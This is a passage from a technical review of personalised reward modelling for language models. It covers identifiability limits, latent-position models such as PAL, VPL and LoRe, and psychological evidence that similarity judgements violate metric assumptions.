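The Borda count and average utility rank responses in the same order if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. This condition fails if some responses are more controversial than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method using only anonymous comparisons will sometimes rank responses differently from their average utility. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about the annotators, no method that fits a model by minimising an average loss can reliably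 estimate how much reward differences vary between people.

Hidden context can also come from the design of the data set. In HH-RLHF, annotators judged some pairs by which response was more helpful and others by which was less harmful, and developers often train one reward model on both. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7 per cent of the prompts, compared with 52.4 per cent for one trained on the helpfulness labels and 25.1 per cent for one trained on both.

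They then trained reward models that predict a range of possible scores for each response instead of one score. Ranking responses by the low end of the range reduced the rate to 13.4 per cent, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. A wide range is a useful warning that labels conflict. But the model learns the range from anonymous labels, so the range doesn't show whether the conflict comes from two sets of instructions, two groups of people or careless answers.

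### Choosing among three responses

Asking people to choose the best of three responses sometimes reveals differences that comparing two at a time does not. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) describes a population in which half the people weight the features of a response by a vector $\beta$ and the other half by $-\beta$. Every comparison of two responses then splits 50–50, just as it would if nobody cared about the features.

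For example, suppose a short, a medium and a long response have rewards of 2, 0 and −2 for half the people and −2, 0 and 2 for the other half. Extending the Bradley–Terry model to three options makes the probability of choosing a response proportional to $e^r$, where $r$ is its reward. The first group chooses the short, medium and long responses 87, 12 and 2 per cent of the time. For the second group, these figures are reversed. Overall, the medium response gets 12 per cent of the choices and the other two get 44 per cent each. If nobody cared about length, each would get a third.

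Chidambaram and colleagues apply a 2012 econometrics theorem by Fox and colleagues, which shows that one choice among three responses from each of an unlimited number of people determines the whole distribution of $\beta$. This result depends heavily on its assumptions. Rewards must be a weighted sum of known features, and one-off errors must follow the logistic form. The features must vary freely in every direction, and the responses people see can't depend on their tastes. The distribution of $\beta$ also can't have too many extreme values.

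Three-way choices still don't show that the differences between people last. If every person switched at random between $\beta$ and $-\beta$ from one day to the next, a single choice from each would produce the same 44, 12 and 44 per cent. We have to assume that people keep their tastes, or ask some of them again on another day.

Chidambaram and colleagues simulated people of two opposite personality types and a third unrelated one, asked each person a single question, and trained a separate language model for each type. When the questions offered two options, the best models for the opposite types correctly predicted 51.5 and 55.0 per cent of their type's preferences. With three options, both figures rose to 58.4 per cent, while accuracy for the third type fell slightly, from 65.1 to 63.4 per cent. Models trained on plentiful data with the types already known reached 71 to 77 per cent, so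 three-way choices closed only part of the gap for the opposite types.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result without using features. It gives each response a utility that varies across people and assumes that these utilities have a joint normal distribution. A developer needs the correlations between utilities for personalisation, because they show whether people who like one response also tend to like another. Comparisons between pairs of responses can't determine these correlations. If all the average utilities are equal, every comparison is 50–50 whatever the correlations are.

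Suppose two of three responses are almost identical. Someone who prefers the different response to one of the copies will almost always prefer it to the other, so the different response gets half of the three-way choices and the copies get a quarter each. If the utilities were independent and equally variable, each response would get a third. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that the three-way percentages determine all the utilities' averages and correlations, apart from an overall scale and a shift common to every response.

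With $n$ responses, their method needs a number of three-way answers that grows roughly as $n^2$, and they prove that no method can do much better. Each pair of responses has to appear together in enough questions to reveal how their utilities are related. Their guarantee also includes the factor $\gamma^{-24}$, where $\gamma$ is a lower limit on the probability of every ordering of three responses. There are six orderings, so $\gamma$ is at most one sixth and the factor is at least $6^{24}$, or about $5 \times 10^{18}$. Like the bounds for triplets, this one can't be used to decide how many answers to collect. The normal distribution also describes only one choice per person, so it leaves open whether the same people would show the same correlations tomorrow.

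### Measuring how strong preferences are

A developer who has to give everyone the same language model may want it to maximise the average reward across user types, which *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* identifies as the best target for a single model. This average depends on how strongly people prefer one response to another, which a single choice reveals little about.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study this problem for rankings of chatbots. Suppose 40 per cent of users favour chatbot A over chatbot B with log-odds of 3, and the other 60 per cent favour B with log-odds of 1.5. The average log-odds are 0.3 in favour of A. But the first group chooses A 95 per cent of the time, and the second chooses B 82 per cent of the time, so A wins only 49 per cent of the comparisons. This happens because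 a preference twice as strong doesn't produce twice as many votes.

If each user compares the two chatbots $d$ times on the same task and A wins $W$ of the comparisons, one of their methods estimates the user's log-odds as

$$H_W - H_{d-W}, \qquad\text{where}\quad H_k = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k \quad\text{and}\quad H_0 = 0.$$

The estimate stays finite even if A wins every time, and its average error shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows. With one comparison per user, it is only a vote count and favours B. In the example, five comparisons per user are enough for the expected average to favour A.

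Let $\Delta$ be the smallest difference in average utility between any two chatbots. Aiyer and Shao prove that on the order of $\log(1/\Delta)$ repeats per user and task are necessary and sufficient to rank the chatbots correctly, given enough users. A simpler method, which caps each user's estimate at the largest possible value before averaging, needs on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ repeats. They also describe a method that randomly varies the number of repeats, so that most users answer a few questions and an occasional user answers many. The average number of repeats per user then stays constant however small $\Delta$ is.

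These results assume that repeats are independent and that everyone follows a Bradley–Terry model with the same known sensitivity to differences in utility. Without a known, shared sensitivity, a careless user with a strong preference would look the same as a careful user with a weak one. Repeats are also scarce in practice. Aiyer and Shao point out that an early data set from the chatbot-ranking site Arena contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three per user across all tasks and chatbots.

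Response times could provide similar information without repeats. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence for each option accumulates at random until the total reaches a boundary, $b$ or $-b$. The evidence drifts towards the preferred option at a rate $v$, which represents the difference in utility. The probability of choosing the first option is $\sigma(2bv)$, as in a Bradley–Terry model, and stronger preferences produce faster decisions.

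The average decision time is $b^2$ if $v = 0$ and $(b/v)\tanh(bv)$ otherwise. With $b = 1$, indifferent people take 1 unit of time on average. Two equal-sized groups with drifts of 2 and −2 also split their votes 50–50, but take only 0.48 units on average. Echenique and colleagues prove that suitably weighting each choice by its response time gives the correct average utility difference, even if every label comes from a different anonymous person. They estimate the unknown boundary from the same data, relying mainly on the fastest responses.

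The result depends on everyone having the same boundary. A hasty person has a lower boundary, so the method would overestimate how strong their preferences are. Response times also include time spent reading. Echenique and colleagues discuss how to adjust for time not spent deciding, and they tested the method on simulations and on choices between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, which take little reading. But reading two long responses may take much longer than choosing between them, and people read at different speeds. Standard preference data sets for language models don't yet record response times.

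Ratings of individual responses can also fix the scale of preferences. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* assumes that rewards are normally distributed and uses two thresholds to determine the mean and variance of each response's reward. In its experiments on real data, other reward models and language-model judges supplied the threshold labels. A reward model gives a response the same score every time, so its labels contain no direct evidence of how much people disagree about that response. People could supply the labels, but the variance would still combine lasting disagreement with one-off errors unless some of them rated the same response twice.

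## Reward models with a latent position for each person

If people disagree in lasting ways, a reward model can give each person a position in a latent space and calculate that person's rewards from it. The data must then record who gave each label, because infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences can produce the same anonymous labels, as Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) note in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. In three such designs, PAL, variational preference learning and LoRe, people share most of the model's parameters, and a few numbers describe each person.

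### PAL: ideal points mixed from prototypes

PAL, the model by Chen and colleagues, has two versions. The first learns $K$ prototypes $p_1, \dots, p_K$, which are typical ideal points, and makes each person's ideal point a weighted average of them:

$$a_u = \sum_{k=1}^K w_{uk}\,p_k, \qquad w_{uk} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^K w_{uk} = 1.$$

Weights that satisfy these two conditions are called simplex weights. A neural network $f$ maps responses and ideal points into a shared space, and person $u$ prefers the response with the smaller $\|f(x,y) - f(a_u)\|^2$.

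In the second version, the ideal depends on the prompt, since someone may want short answers to factual questions and long ones to requests for stories. The reward is then an inner product,

$$r_u(x,y) = f(y)^\top \sum_{k=1}^K w_{uk}\,g_k(x),$$

where $g_k(x)$ is the ideal of prototype $k$ for prompt $x$. In either version, a new person adds only $K$ weights to fit.

PAL did well when Chen and colleagues built disagreement into the data. They added colour filters to images so that two simulated groups preferred different colours. In one setting, PAL predicted 95.2 per cent of choices correctly, compared with 75.4 per cent for a single reward. On real people's judgements of Reddit summaries, the number of prototypes made little difference to accuracy. With one prototype, which gives everyone the same ideal, accuracy was 59.3 per cent. It was 59.7 per cent with five prototypes and 59.5 per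 cent with ten.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the way researchers collect preference data removes much of the disagreement between labellers. Labellers often follow strict rubrics, and the researchers who collected the summary data kept only labellers who agreed with them often enough. In the training data of Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of preferences between images, users disagreed on only 701 of the 12,487 pairs labelled by more than one user.

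Even with plenty of disagreement, PAL's labels may not determine which responses are similar. Suppose a short, a medium and a long response are at −1, 0 and 1 on a line, and a person's ideal is at $u$. We can add a second dimension and move the responses to about (−0.25, 0.97), (0, 0) and (0.25, 0.97), and the ideal to $(4u, 0)$. For someone with $u = 1$, the squared distances change from 4, 1 and 0 to 19, 16 and 15. The differences between the squared distances stay the same for every $u$, so no one's preferences change. But the short response is now closest to the long one instead of the medium one.

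The same construction works for any set of responses. We shrink their coordinates, enlarge everyone's ideal by the same factor, and use one extra dimension to restore each response's distance from the origin. A network flexible enough to make this change can fit the labels equally well in either space. The uniqueness theorem for internal unfolding doesn't rule this out, because it assumes the correct number of dimensions.

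### Variational preference learning: a code inferred from labels

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, use one network, the encoder, to read some of a person's labels $D_u$ and produce a normal distribution $q(z \mid D_u)$ over possible codes $z$ for that person. A second network, the decoder, calculates the reward $r(x, y, z)$. If $y_1$ is the preferred response, training maximises the average of

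$$\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_1,z) - r(x,y_2,z)\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid D_u)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big).$$

The first term favours codes that help predict the person's choices. The second pulls the codes towards a standard normal distribution, so a new person's code is likely to fall in a region the decoder has learned to handle. The encoder needs only a few answers from a new person, between two and eight in the language experiments, to produce a code without further training.

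Poddar and colleagues tested the method, usually called VPL, on two simulated users. One chose responses by their helpfulness scores and the other by their honesty scores, and the test used only pairs on which they disagreed. With a small GPT-2 model, VPL predicted 74.8 per cent of the choices correctly, while a single reward for both users was right about half the time. With four simulated users, VPL was right 61.5 per cent of the time and the single reward 53.5 per cent.

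The decoder can undo any invertible change to the codes, so predictions don't determine how far apart two people's codes should be. The penalty discourages some changes, such as stretching the whole space, but it reflects an assumption about how codes are distributed rather than evidence about people. Poddar and colleagues found that rewards had very different scales for different codes. Simulated users with fixed scores make no errors, and error-free labels don't determine the scale of the rewards. The paper therefore replaces each reward with the probability that the person would prefer the response to a randomly chosen alternative. This puts everyone's rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, but it doesn't show whose preferences are stronger.

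A more serious problem is that the decoder's predictions may not depend on the code. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrained VPL on data from four simulated types of user, with two Llama models and three values of $\beta$. In all six cases, VPL gave everyone practically the same code, and its accuracy was about 57 per cent, the same as for a single reward. On data with two types, codes varied between people in most settings, but accuracy was still within about 0.2 percentage points of a single reward when Kim and Kim compared the two directly. A latent space can therefore contain variation that is almost useless for prediction.

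Reversing all of a person's choices creates an imaginary person with opposite tastes. The remedy adds a penalty that encourages the encoder to give these two people opposite average codes. Together with changes to both networks, this raised accuracy with four types to about 62 per cent. The people were again simulated.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* by Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) examines a similar design, in which a transformer infers a new person's reward from examples of their choices. They prove that some predictions remain biased even with unlimited examples, and conclude that binary labels are insufficient. But the proof covers only a transformer with a single linear-attention layer. This layer averages the feature differences, with signs set by the person's choices, and applies a fixed linear map. Recovering the person's weights from that average requires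 a nonlinear function. Under the paper's assumptions, which include known features and a Bradley–Terry model, logistic regression on the same labels would recover the weights. The bias therefore comes from the architecture, although response times remove it in the paper's analysis.

### LoRe: a shared basis with personal weights

LoRe (low-rank reward modelling, unrelated to the ordinal embedding method LORE) is simpler. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, start with the $d$ features $e(x,y)$ that an existing reward model calculates for a response. They learn a matrix $V$ with $d$ rows and $K$ columns, where each column is a direction in the feature space that defines one basic reward. Person $u$'s reward is

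$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V w_u,$$

where $w_u$ is a vector of simplex weights. Training fits $V$ and everyone's weights together. For a new person, $V$ stays fixed and only the weights are fitted. As Bose and colleagues point out, the second version of PAL has the same form, with basic rewards that come from neural networks.

LoRe's reported accuracy on PRISM was 71.0 per cent with fewer than four training examples per person, compared with 62.5 per cent for a single reward. On Reddit summaries, with 150 labels from each person in the training group, the figures were 66.5 and 63.7 per cent. LoRe also did best on simulated people, scoring 93.8 per cent against 86.4 per cent for a single reward when tastes were most diverse. That test suited LoRe well because each simulated person's reward was a weighted average of ten existing reward models.

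*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) later reported an error in LoRe's released code. The code stored each preferred response as plain text and each rejected one as a list, which added brackets and quotation marks to the rejected responses, so a reward model could identify the preferred response from the punctuation alone. Correcting the error reduced accuracy on held-out pairs from about 98 per cent to about 59 per cent, no better than the existing reward model that supplied the features.

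According to Eldagla and colleagues, the LoRe team confirmed in private correspondence that the error had affected the published figures, but it isn't clear by how much. The published accuracy on PRISM was 71 per cent, not 98, and the punctuation should also have helped the single reward, which scored only 62.5 per cent. Until someone repeats the original experiments with corrected data, those figures are weak evidence that LoRe's personal weights help.

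An independent test of PAL and VPL in *SynthesizeMe!* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) was also discouraging. It used a benchmark built from real users of PRISM and Chatbot Arena. The table shows accuracy on PRISM in the two papers, using an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Bose and colleagues (%) | Ryan and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 62.5 | 64.3 |
| VPL | 61.4 | 58.2 |
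| PAL | 64.9 | 54.2 |
| LoRe | 71.0 | not tested |

Neither personalised method beat the single reward, but the columns aren't directly comparable. Ryan and colleagues kept only pairs on which several language-model judges disagreed, and they trained the single reward on a larger, unfiltered set of labels, which gave it an advantage.

### Axes without a fixed meaning

It is tempting to give the columns of $V$ names such as "detail" and "warmth" and to read $w_u$ as a profile of the person. But if the weights can take any values, we can choose any invertible $K \times K$ matrix $R$, replace $V$ by $VR$ and replace every $w_u$ by $R^{-1}w_u$. Then

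$$(VR)(R^{-1}w_u) = V w_u,$$

and no one's reward changes for any response.

For example, suppose the two columns are detail and warmth, and someone has weights of 1 and −1. They seem to like detail and dislike warmth. Now use "detail plus warmth" and "detail minus warmth" as the columns. The same person has weights of 0 and 1, so they seem to care about only one thing. **The labels can determine each person's reward function, but not the axes that describe it.**

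Distances between people aren't fixed either. Multiplying the warmth column by 10 divides everyone's warmth weight by 10, which can bring two people who seemed far apart close together. Clusters of users in the raw weights may therefore depend on how the fitting scaled the columns. It is safer to compare how two people's reward functions score the same responses, because those scores don't change with $R$.

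Personal labels reveal more than pooled ones, because people with $K$ independent reward functions can determine a $K$-dimensional subspace of the features instead of one direction. But as with a single linear reward, the labels don't determine the distances between responses, even within that subspace.

### What simplex weights restrict

Simplex weights rule out most choices of $R$, because the new weights must still be non-negative and add up to 1. They don't rule out all of them. Suppose two people have the reward directions $v_1$ and $v_2$, and the model makes these its two columns, so each person is a pure type. We could instead use the columns

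$$v_1' = 2v_1 - v_2 \quad\text{and}\quad v_2' = 2v_2 - v_1.$$

Since $v_1 = \tfrac23 v_1' + \tfrac13 v_2'$, the first person is now two-thirds the first type and one-third the second. Everyone whose direction is a mixture of $v_1$ and $v_2$ still has valid simplex weights, and no reward has changed. We can therefore move the types further apart without affecting the fit, unless we assume that some people are pure types or that the types are as close together as the data allow.

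The restriction also limits which people the model can describe. With one column, every weight must be 1, so everyone has the same reward. If weights can be negative as well as positive, a single column can describe both people who like something and people who dislike it. Eldagla and colleagues confirmed this on simulated people with strongly conflicting tastes. With one column, LoRe's accuracy was 50.9 per cent, while a model with signed weights reached 89.0 per cent. With two columns, LoRe reached 88.8 per cent.

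If people's weights are bounded, a simplex with $K+1$ corners can enclose all the signed combinations of $K$ columns, so simplex weights require at most one extra column. That column matters little when $K$ is large, but can be decisive when $K$ is 1.

### Counting what each person must supply

LoRe represents each response with 4,096 numbers. A full Mahalanobis metric on them has $4096 \times 4097 / 2 = 8{,}390{,}656$ unknowns, plus 4,096 for each person's ideal point. According to the impossibility theorem of Wang and colleagues, such a metric cannot be determined if each person makes at most 4,096 comparisons among items in general position.

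The theorem doesn't carry over directly to LoRe, because its proof gives each person as many free numbers as there are features. These can absorb any error in the shared metric. In LoRe, a person has only $K$ weights. If they report more than $K$ exact reward differences, the surplus must constrain the shared matrix $V$. Suppose $N$ people each report $m$ differences. After we subtract the $K^2$ numbers in $R$ that have no effect, there are $dK + NK - K^2$ unknowns, so we need

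$$N(m - K) \ge K(d - K).$$

With 4,096 features and eight columns, the right-hand side is 32,704. At least 16,352 people are needed if each supplies 10 measurements, and at least 2,044 if each supplies 24.

A version of the theorem applies if each person makes at most $K$ comparisons. With unrestricted weights, we could take almost any other matrix $V'$ and find weights that reproduce everyone's answers. Simplex weights restrict this freedom, but they are an assumption, and so is the low rank. A model with eight columns will fit at most eight directions even if people's rewards depend on 50.

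The count is also only a minimum, and it assumes exact measurements, whereas real labels are yes-or-no answers with errors. In the main experiment by Eldagla and colleagues, 200 people supplied about 27,000 training labels. A model with eight columns has about 34,000 unknowns after subtracting $K^2$, so these labels couldn't determine $V$ even if they were exact measurements. A separate direction for each person would be even harder to determine, because each person supplied only about 135 training labels for 4,096 weights. Fitted directions therefore depend heavily on the penalties that developers use in training.

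### Separating the shared part from the personal part

Reward Basis Decomposition, the method that Eldagla and colleagues propose, allows signed weights and splits them into two parts:

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar w + \delta_u).$$

Everyone shares $\bar w$, and $\delta_u$ is person $u$'s departure from it. Separate penalties limit the size of the shared direction $V\bar w$ and of the personal departures $V\delta_u$. Changing the basis affects neither $V\bar w$ nor $V\delta_u$. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero after training gives a single reward for everyone, so we can measure how much the personal part adds.

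Reward Basis Decomposition was tested on Community Alignment, a data set of preferences from five countries, using 200 people who had labelled a median of 225 pairs each. The existing reward model predicted 64.0 per cent of held-out choices, and Reward Basis Decomposition improved on this by 3.0 percentage points. LoRe, trained on the same corrected data, did 3.2 points worse than the existing model when it had five or more columns. It fitted 99.5 per cent of its training labels but predicted only 61 per cent of the held-out ones, whereas Reward Basis Decomposition fitted 72.5 per cent and predicted 67 per cent.

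All of the improvement came from the shared direction. The personal terms changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points. Removing the penalty on them made no difference, so the penalty wasn't suppressing a useful signal. The personal terms also didn't help among the 37 people with at least 250 pairs each. The ± figure measures variation between fits and excludes the uncertainty from sampling only 200 people.

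Personal terms didn't improve predictions for new people either. For 60 people outside the training data, the shared direction alone predicted 66.6 per cent of choices. Fitting $\delta_u$ to five labels reduced this to 65.4 per cent, and fitting it to 50 labels gave 66.1 per cent.

PRISM has much less data per person than Community Alignment, with a median of 15 held-out pairs per person among its 1,029 people. Eldagla and colleagues fitted a direction to each person and found that it predicted that person's choices about as well as a direction fitted to someone else, as on Community Alignment.

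Even the shared direction is hard to interpret. Fitting it to two separate halves of a larger Community Alignment sample gave two directions with a cosine of only 0.37, where 1 would mean the same direction. Yet the two directions predicted choices almost equally well, and their scores for held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.92. Very different directions can give similar scores if the responses hardly vary in the ways that the directions differ.

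### Planted signals and the limits of the null result

The personal terms might have failed because people don't differ or because the method can't detect their differences. To test the method, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 simulated people with known tastes, who all judged the same pool of responses. A single direction for everyone predicted 52 per cent of their choices, while a separate direction for each person predicted 91 per cent. But in a related test, the method matched only about half of the simulated people to their own true direction rather than to someone else's, so accurate predictions didn't guarantee an accurate position.

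They also planted a preference in the real PRISM features by choosing one direction, removing the existing preference along it, and giving two groups of people opposite preferences. With about 15 pairs per person, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent. PRISM therefore has enough data per person to reveal some personal preferences.

However, the planted preference was very strong. Even at the weakest level reported, its size was half the length of a typical difference between two responses' features. If real differences were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, their typical size along any one direction would be only $1/64$ of that length, about 32 times smaller than the planted signal. The test also used only two groups, with exactly opposite tastes. It provides little evidence about whether the method could detect many weak preferences that vary from person to person.

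Eldagla and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to what the method can recover from these features and data. The features come from one reward model, whose training may have removed information about matters on which people differ. A linear reward would also miss a taste that changes with the prompt, such as wanting warmth in personal advice but not in tax answers. People's inconsistency makes any such tastes harder to find.

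Other evidence suggests that people's labels contain person-specific information. In the colour experiment by Canal and colleagues, a separate metric for each person outperformed a shared one once each person had given enough answers. The colours had only three features, so those answers provided far more information about each unknown than the labels in PRISM or Community Alignment do.

Ryan and colleagues instead describe the person in words. Their method, SynthesizeMe, uses a language model to generate possible reasons for each of the person's choices, keeps those that help to predict other choices, and summarises them as a persona. A language-model judge then receives the persona, some of the person's past choices, or both. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the method improved accuracy over the best judge without it by 4.4 percentage points on Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points on PRISM.

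Part of this gain may come from shared tastes, because one person's choices also reflect what most people like. Giving the judge another person's choices would help to separate shared tastes from individual ones. But the personas do seem to contain some information specific to their user. PRISM participants had described in their own words what they wanted from a chatbot. Another language model rated the 70-billion-parameter model's personas a strong match for their own user's description in 56 per cent of cases, and for a random user's description in about 47 per cent.

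The gains were much smaller when the reward model had already learned the population's shared tastes. A 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on everyone's labels scored 71.5 per cent on Chatbot Arena and 63.5 per cent on PRISM, well above the personalised judges' scores. Adding personas to its training raised these scores by 0.7 and 0.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

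## Judgements that no single metric can represent

Giving each person their own ideal point, or even their own metric, helps only if that person's answers fit some metric. The answers about the lemon sorbet, the lemon tart and the ice cream cone didn't fit any metric, although each answer was sensible. Since the 1970s, psychologists have gathered evidence that similarity judgements break the rules of distance in several ways. Triplets can reveal only some of these violations.

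### The smallest contradiction

We write $a$ for the sorbet, $b$ for the tart, $c$ for the cone and $ab$ for the distance between $a$ and $b$. The answers with anchors $a$, $c$ and $b$ are $ab < ac$, $ac < bc$ and $bc < ab$ respectively. Together they require $ab < ac < bc < ab$, which is impossible in any number of dimensions. Two answers contradict each other only if they are opposite answers to the same question, so a contradiction among answers to different questions needs at least three.

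The three questions have eight possible sets of answers. Six of them match the six ways to rank three distances, and the other two are cycles. Someone who tosses a coin for every answer will therefore produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

The contradiction requires only symmetry, meaning that the distance from $a$ to $b$ equals the distance from $b$ to $a$, and doesn't depend on the triangle inequality. Haghiri and colleagues note that machine learning researchers often assume a dissimilarity that is symmetric but not necessarily a metric. Without symmetry, the three answers involve six different numbers and no longer conflict. A fixed asymmetric dissimilarity fails to represent a set of answers only if those from a single anchor form a cycle, for example if $b$ is closer to $a$ than $c$ is, $c$ is closer than $d$, and $d$ is closer than $b$.

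### When the order of the items matters

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that similarity isn't symmetric. Of 69 Israeli students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two other groups of 77 students rated the same 21 pairs of countries on a 20-point scale, with the countries in opposite orders. On average, they gave higher ratings when the less prominent country came first, as in "Poland is similar to the USSR".

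The effect also appeared in an experiment that didn't ask for similarity ratings. 32 people saw two letters in quick succession, one of them a standard they knew in advance, and said whether the letters were identical. They wrongly answered "same" 17.1 per cent of the time when the standard contained the other letter, as E contains F, and 12.4 per cent of the time when the other letter contained the standard. These asymmetries are fairly small, and Tversky accepted that symmetry is a useful approximation in many settings.

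His explanation, the contrast model, represents items as sets of features. If $A$ and $B$ are the features of $a$ and $b$, and $f$ adds up the importance of a set of features, the similarity of $a$ to $b$ is

$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A).$$

The first term adds up the importance of the shared features, and the others do the same for the features that only one item has. People focus more on the subject of the comparison, so $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. Suppose China's features have a total importance of 10, North Korea's have a total of 4, and the features they share account for 3 of each total. With $\theta = \alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the similarity of North Korea to China is −1.5 and that of China to North Korea is −4.5.

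No triplet question compares these two numbers, because a triplet compares two different items with the same anchor. The asymmetry can't show up indirectly either. Since $f(A - B) = f(A) - f(A \cap B)$, we can rewrite the model as

$$S(a,b) = (\theta + \alpha + \beta)\, f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A) - \beta f(B).$$

The term $\alpha f(A)$ is the same for both comparisons from anchor $a$, so it cancels. Replacing it with $\beta f(A)$ gives a symmetric measure that produces the same triplets. Those triplets contain no cycles, so a map with enough dimensions can fit them. **Triplets can't be used to detect an asymmetry that comes only from fixed differences in prominence.** The map represents those differences by placing items with many important features further from everything else.

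A repeatable cycle is therefore evidence against symmetric distance, the contrast model with fixed, additive feature weights, and any other model that adds a fixed bias for each item to a symmetric distance.

### When other items change the answer

Feature weights may not be fixed. Tversky showed people a neutral face and asked which of three other faces was most like it. When the options were one frowning face and two smiling ones, 44 per cent chose the frowning face and 42 per cent chose a particular smiling face. For a separate group, a second frowning face replaced the other smiling one. In this group, 12 per cent chose the original frowning face and 80 per cent chose the remaining smiling face.

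Vote splitting could explain part of this change, because two frowning faces compete for the same supporters, but it can't explain all of it. In the first group, 44 per cent put the frowning face ahead of the smiling one, so if everyone's ranking were fixed, at most 56 per cent of the second group should have chosen the smiling face. With 50 people in each group, chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 56 and 80 per cent.

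A similar result with countries is less convincing. When people were asked whether Sweden, Poland or Hungary was most like Austria, 49 per cent chose Sweden and 36 per cent chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, Sweden fell to 14 per cent and Hungary rose to 60 per cent. If people's rankings were fixed, Hungary could have gained at most Poland's 15 per cent, for a total of 51 per cent. The result exceeds that limit, but each group had only 35 people, so the excess could be due to chance. Over 20 such experiments, the average shift was 9 percentage points, but part of that may come from vote splitting.

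Tversky's explanation is that people give more weight to features that help them group the items in front of them. A triplet has no third option, but its anchor can similarly draw attention to a feature, as the sorbet does to lemon. Such context effects can produce cycles.

Triplets are less likely to reveal how the whole list of items affects judgements. Tversky found that people rated neighbouring countries as more similar when the list mixed European and American pairs than when every pair came from one continent. If everyone in a triplet study sees the same list, the answers can't show how a different list would have changed them. *Respects for Similarity* quotes Murphy and Medin's 1985 conclusion that there is no single answer to how similar two objects are, because feature weights vary with context and task.

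### Distances that don't add up

The triangle inequality requires the distance from $a$ to $c$ to be at most the distance from $a$ to $b$ plus the distance from $b$ to $c$. Tversky questioned this requirement with an example based on William James, in which Jamaica is like Cuba because they are geographically close, and Cuba is like Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not alike at all.

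Triplets can't test this rule by itself, because any consistent ranking of distances fits some metric, as Keller and Petrov showed.

The rule does have consequences for order if we combine it with segmental additivity, which says that distances along a straight line add up. Suppose shapes differ in size and tilt. Shapes $p$, $q$ and $r$ have the same tilt and increase in size, so $pr = pq + qr$. Shape $a$ differs from $b$ only in size, and $b$ differs from $c$ only in tilt. If people find $p$ and $q$ at least as different as $a$ and $b$, and $q$ and $r$ at least as different as $b$ and $c$, then

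$$ac \le ab + bc \le pq + qr = pr.$$

People who find $a$ and $c$ more different than $p$ and $r$ contradict at least one of the two assumptions. Tversky and Gati (1982), in *Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality*, found such a pattern with house plants, parallelograms, schematic faces and histograms. Items that differed in two separable attributes seemed more different than the assumptions allow. The result held for direct judgements of similarity, classification, inference and recognition errors.

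Every straight-line map satisfies both assumptions, but an ordinal embedding can still fit such data by placing the items that differ only in size along a curve. The finding is therefore a problem mainly for researchers who want straight axes that correspond to known attributes. *Representations of qualitative and quantitative dimensions* (1982) reports another problem with such axes, based on judgements from 244 students. Giving two items the same value on a new attribute made them seem more similar, but adding a shared coordinate does not change the distance between them in a Euclidean map.

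A more recent test used numerical ratings. Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, assumed that similarity equals $e^{-\text{distance}}$, a rule that Shepard proposed in 1987. The triangle inequality then becomes

$$S(a,c) \ge S(a,b) \times S(b,c).$$

Yearsley and colleagues asked 431 people online to rate the similarity of pairs from 19 sets of three countries or 21 sets of three other items, such as a razor, a knife and a fork. The ratings violated the inequality, but this conclusion depends on how the analyst converts the nine-point scale into similarities. Yearsley and colleagues convert the lowest rating to 0, which corresponds to an infinite distance, so ratings of 3, 3 and 1 become 0.25, 0.25 and 0, which violate the inequality. Dividing the ratings by nine instead gives ⅓, ⅓ and ⅑, which just satisfy it.

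The alternative they propose also shows how much depends on the conversion from similarity to distance. It represents items as directions, and in the simplest case similarity is the squared cosine of the angle between them. If Cuba is at 45 degrees to both Jamaica and Russia, which are at right angles to each other, the similarities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. These violate the inequality for similarities, but the angles, 45, 45 and 90 degrees, are valid distances, and triplets based on them would fit a map.

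### One item close to everything

Some patterns fit a map only if it has many dimensions. For example, people may find each of 20 fruits more like the word "fruit" than like any other fruit. A map that fits these judgements must make "fruit" the nearest neighbour of all 20. In a plane, an item can be the nearest neighbour of at most five others, ignoring ties. If $i$ is the nearest neighbour of both $j$ and $k$, then $jk$ is the longest side of the triangle they form, so the angle at $i$ is more than 60 degrees. Only five such angles fit around a point. In three dimensions the limit is 12.

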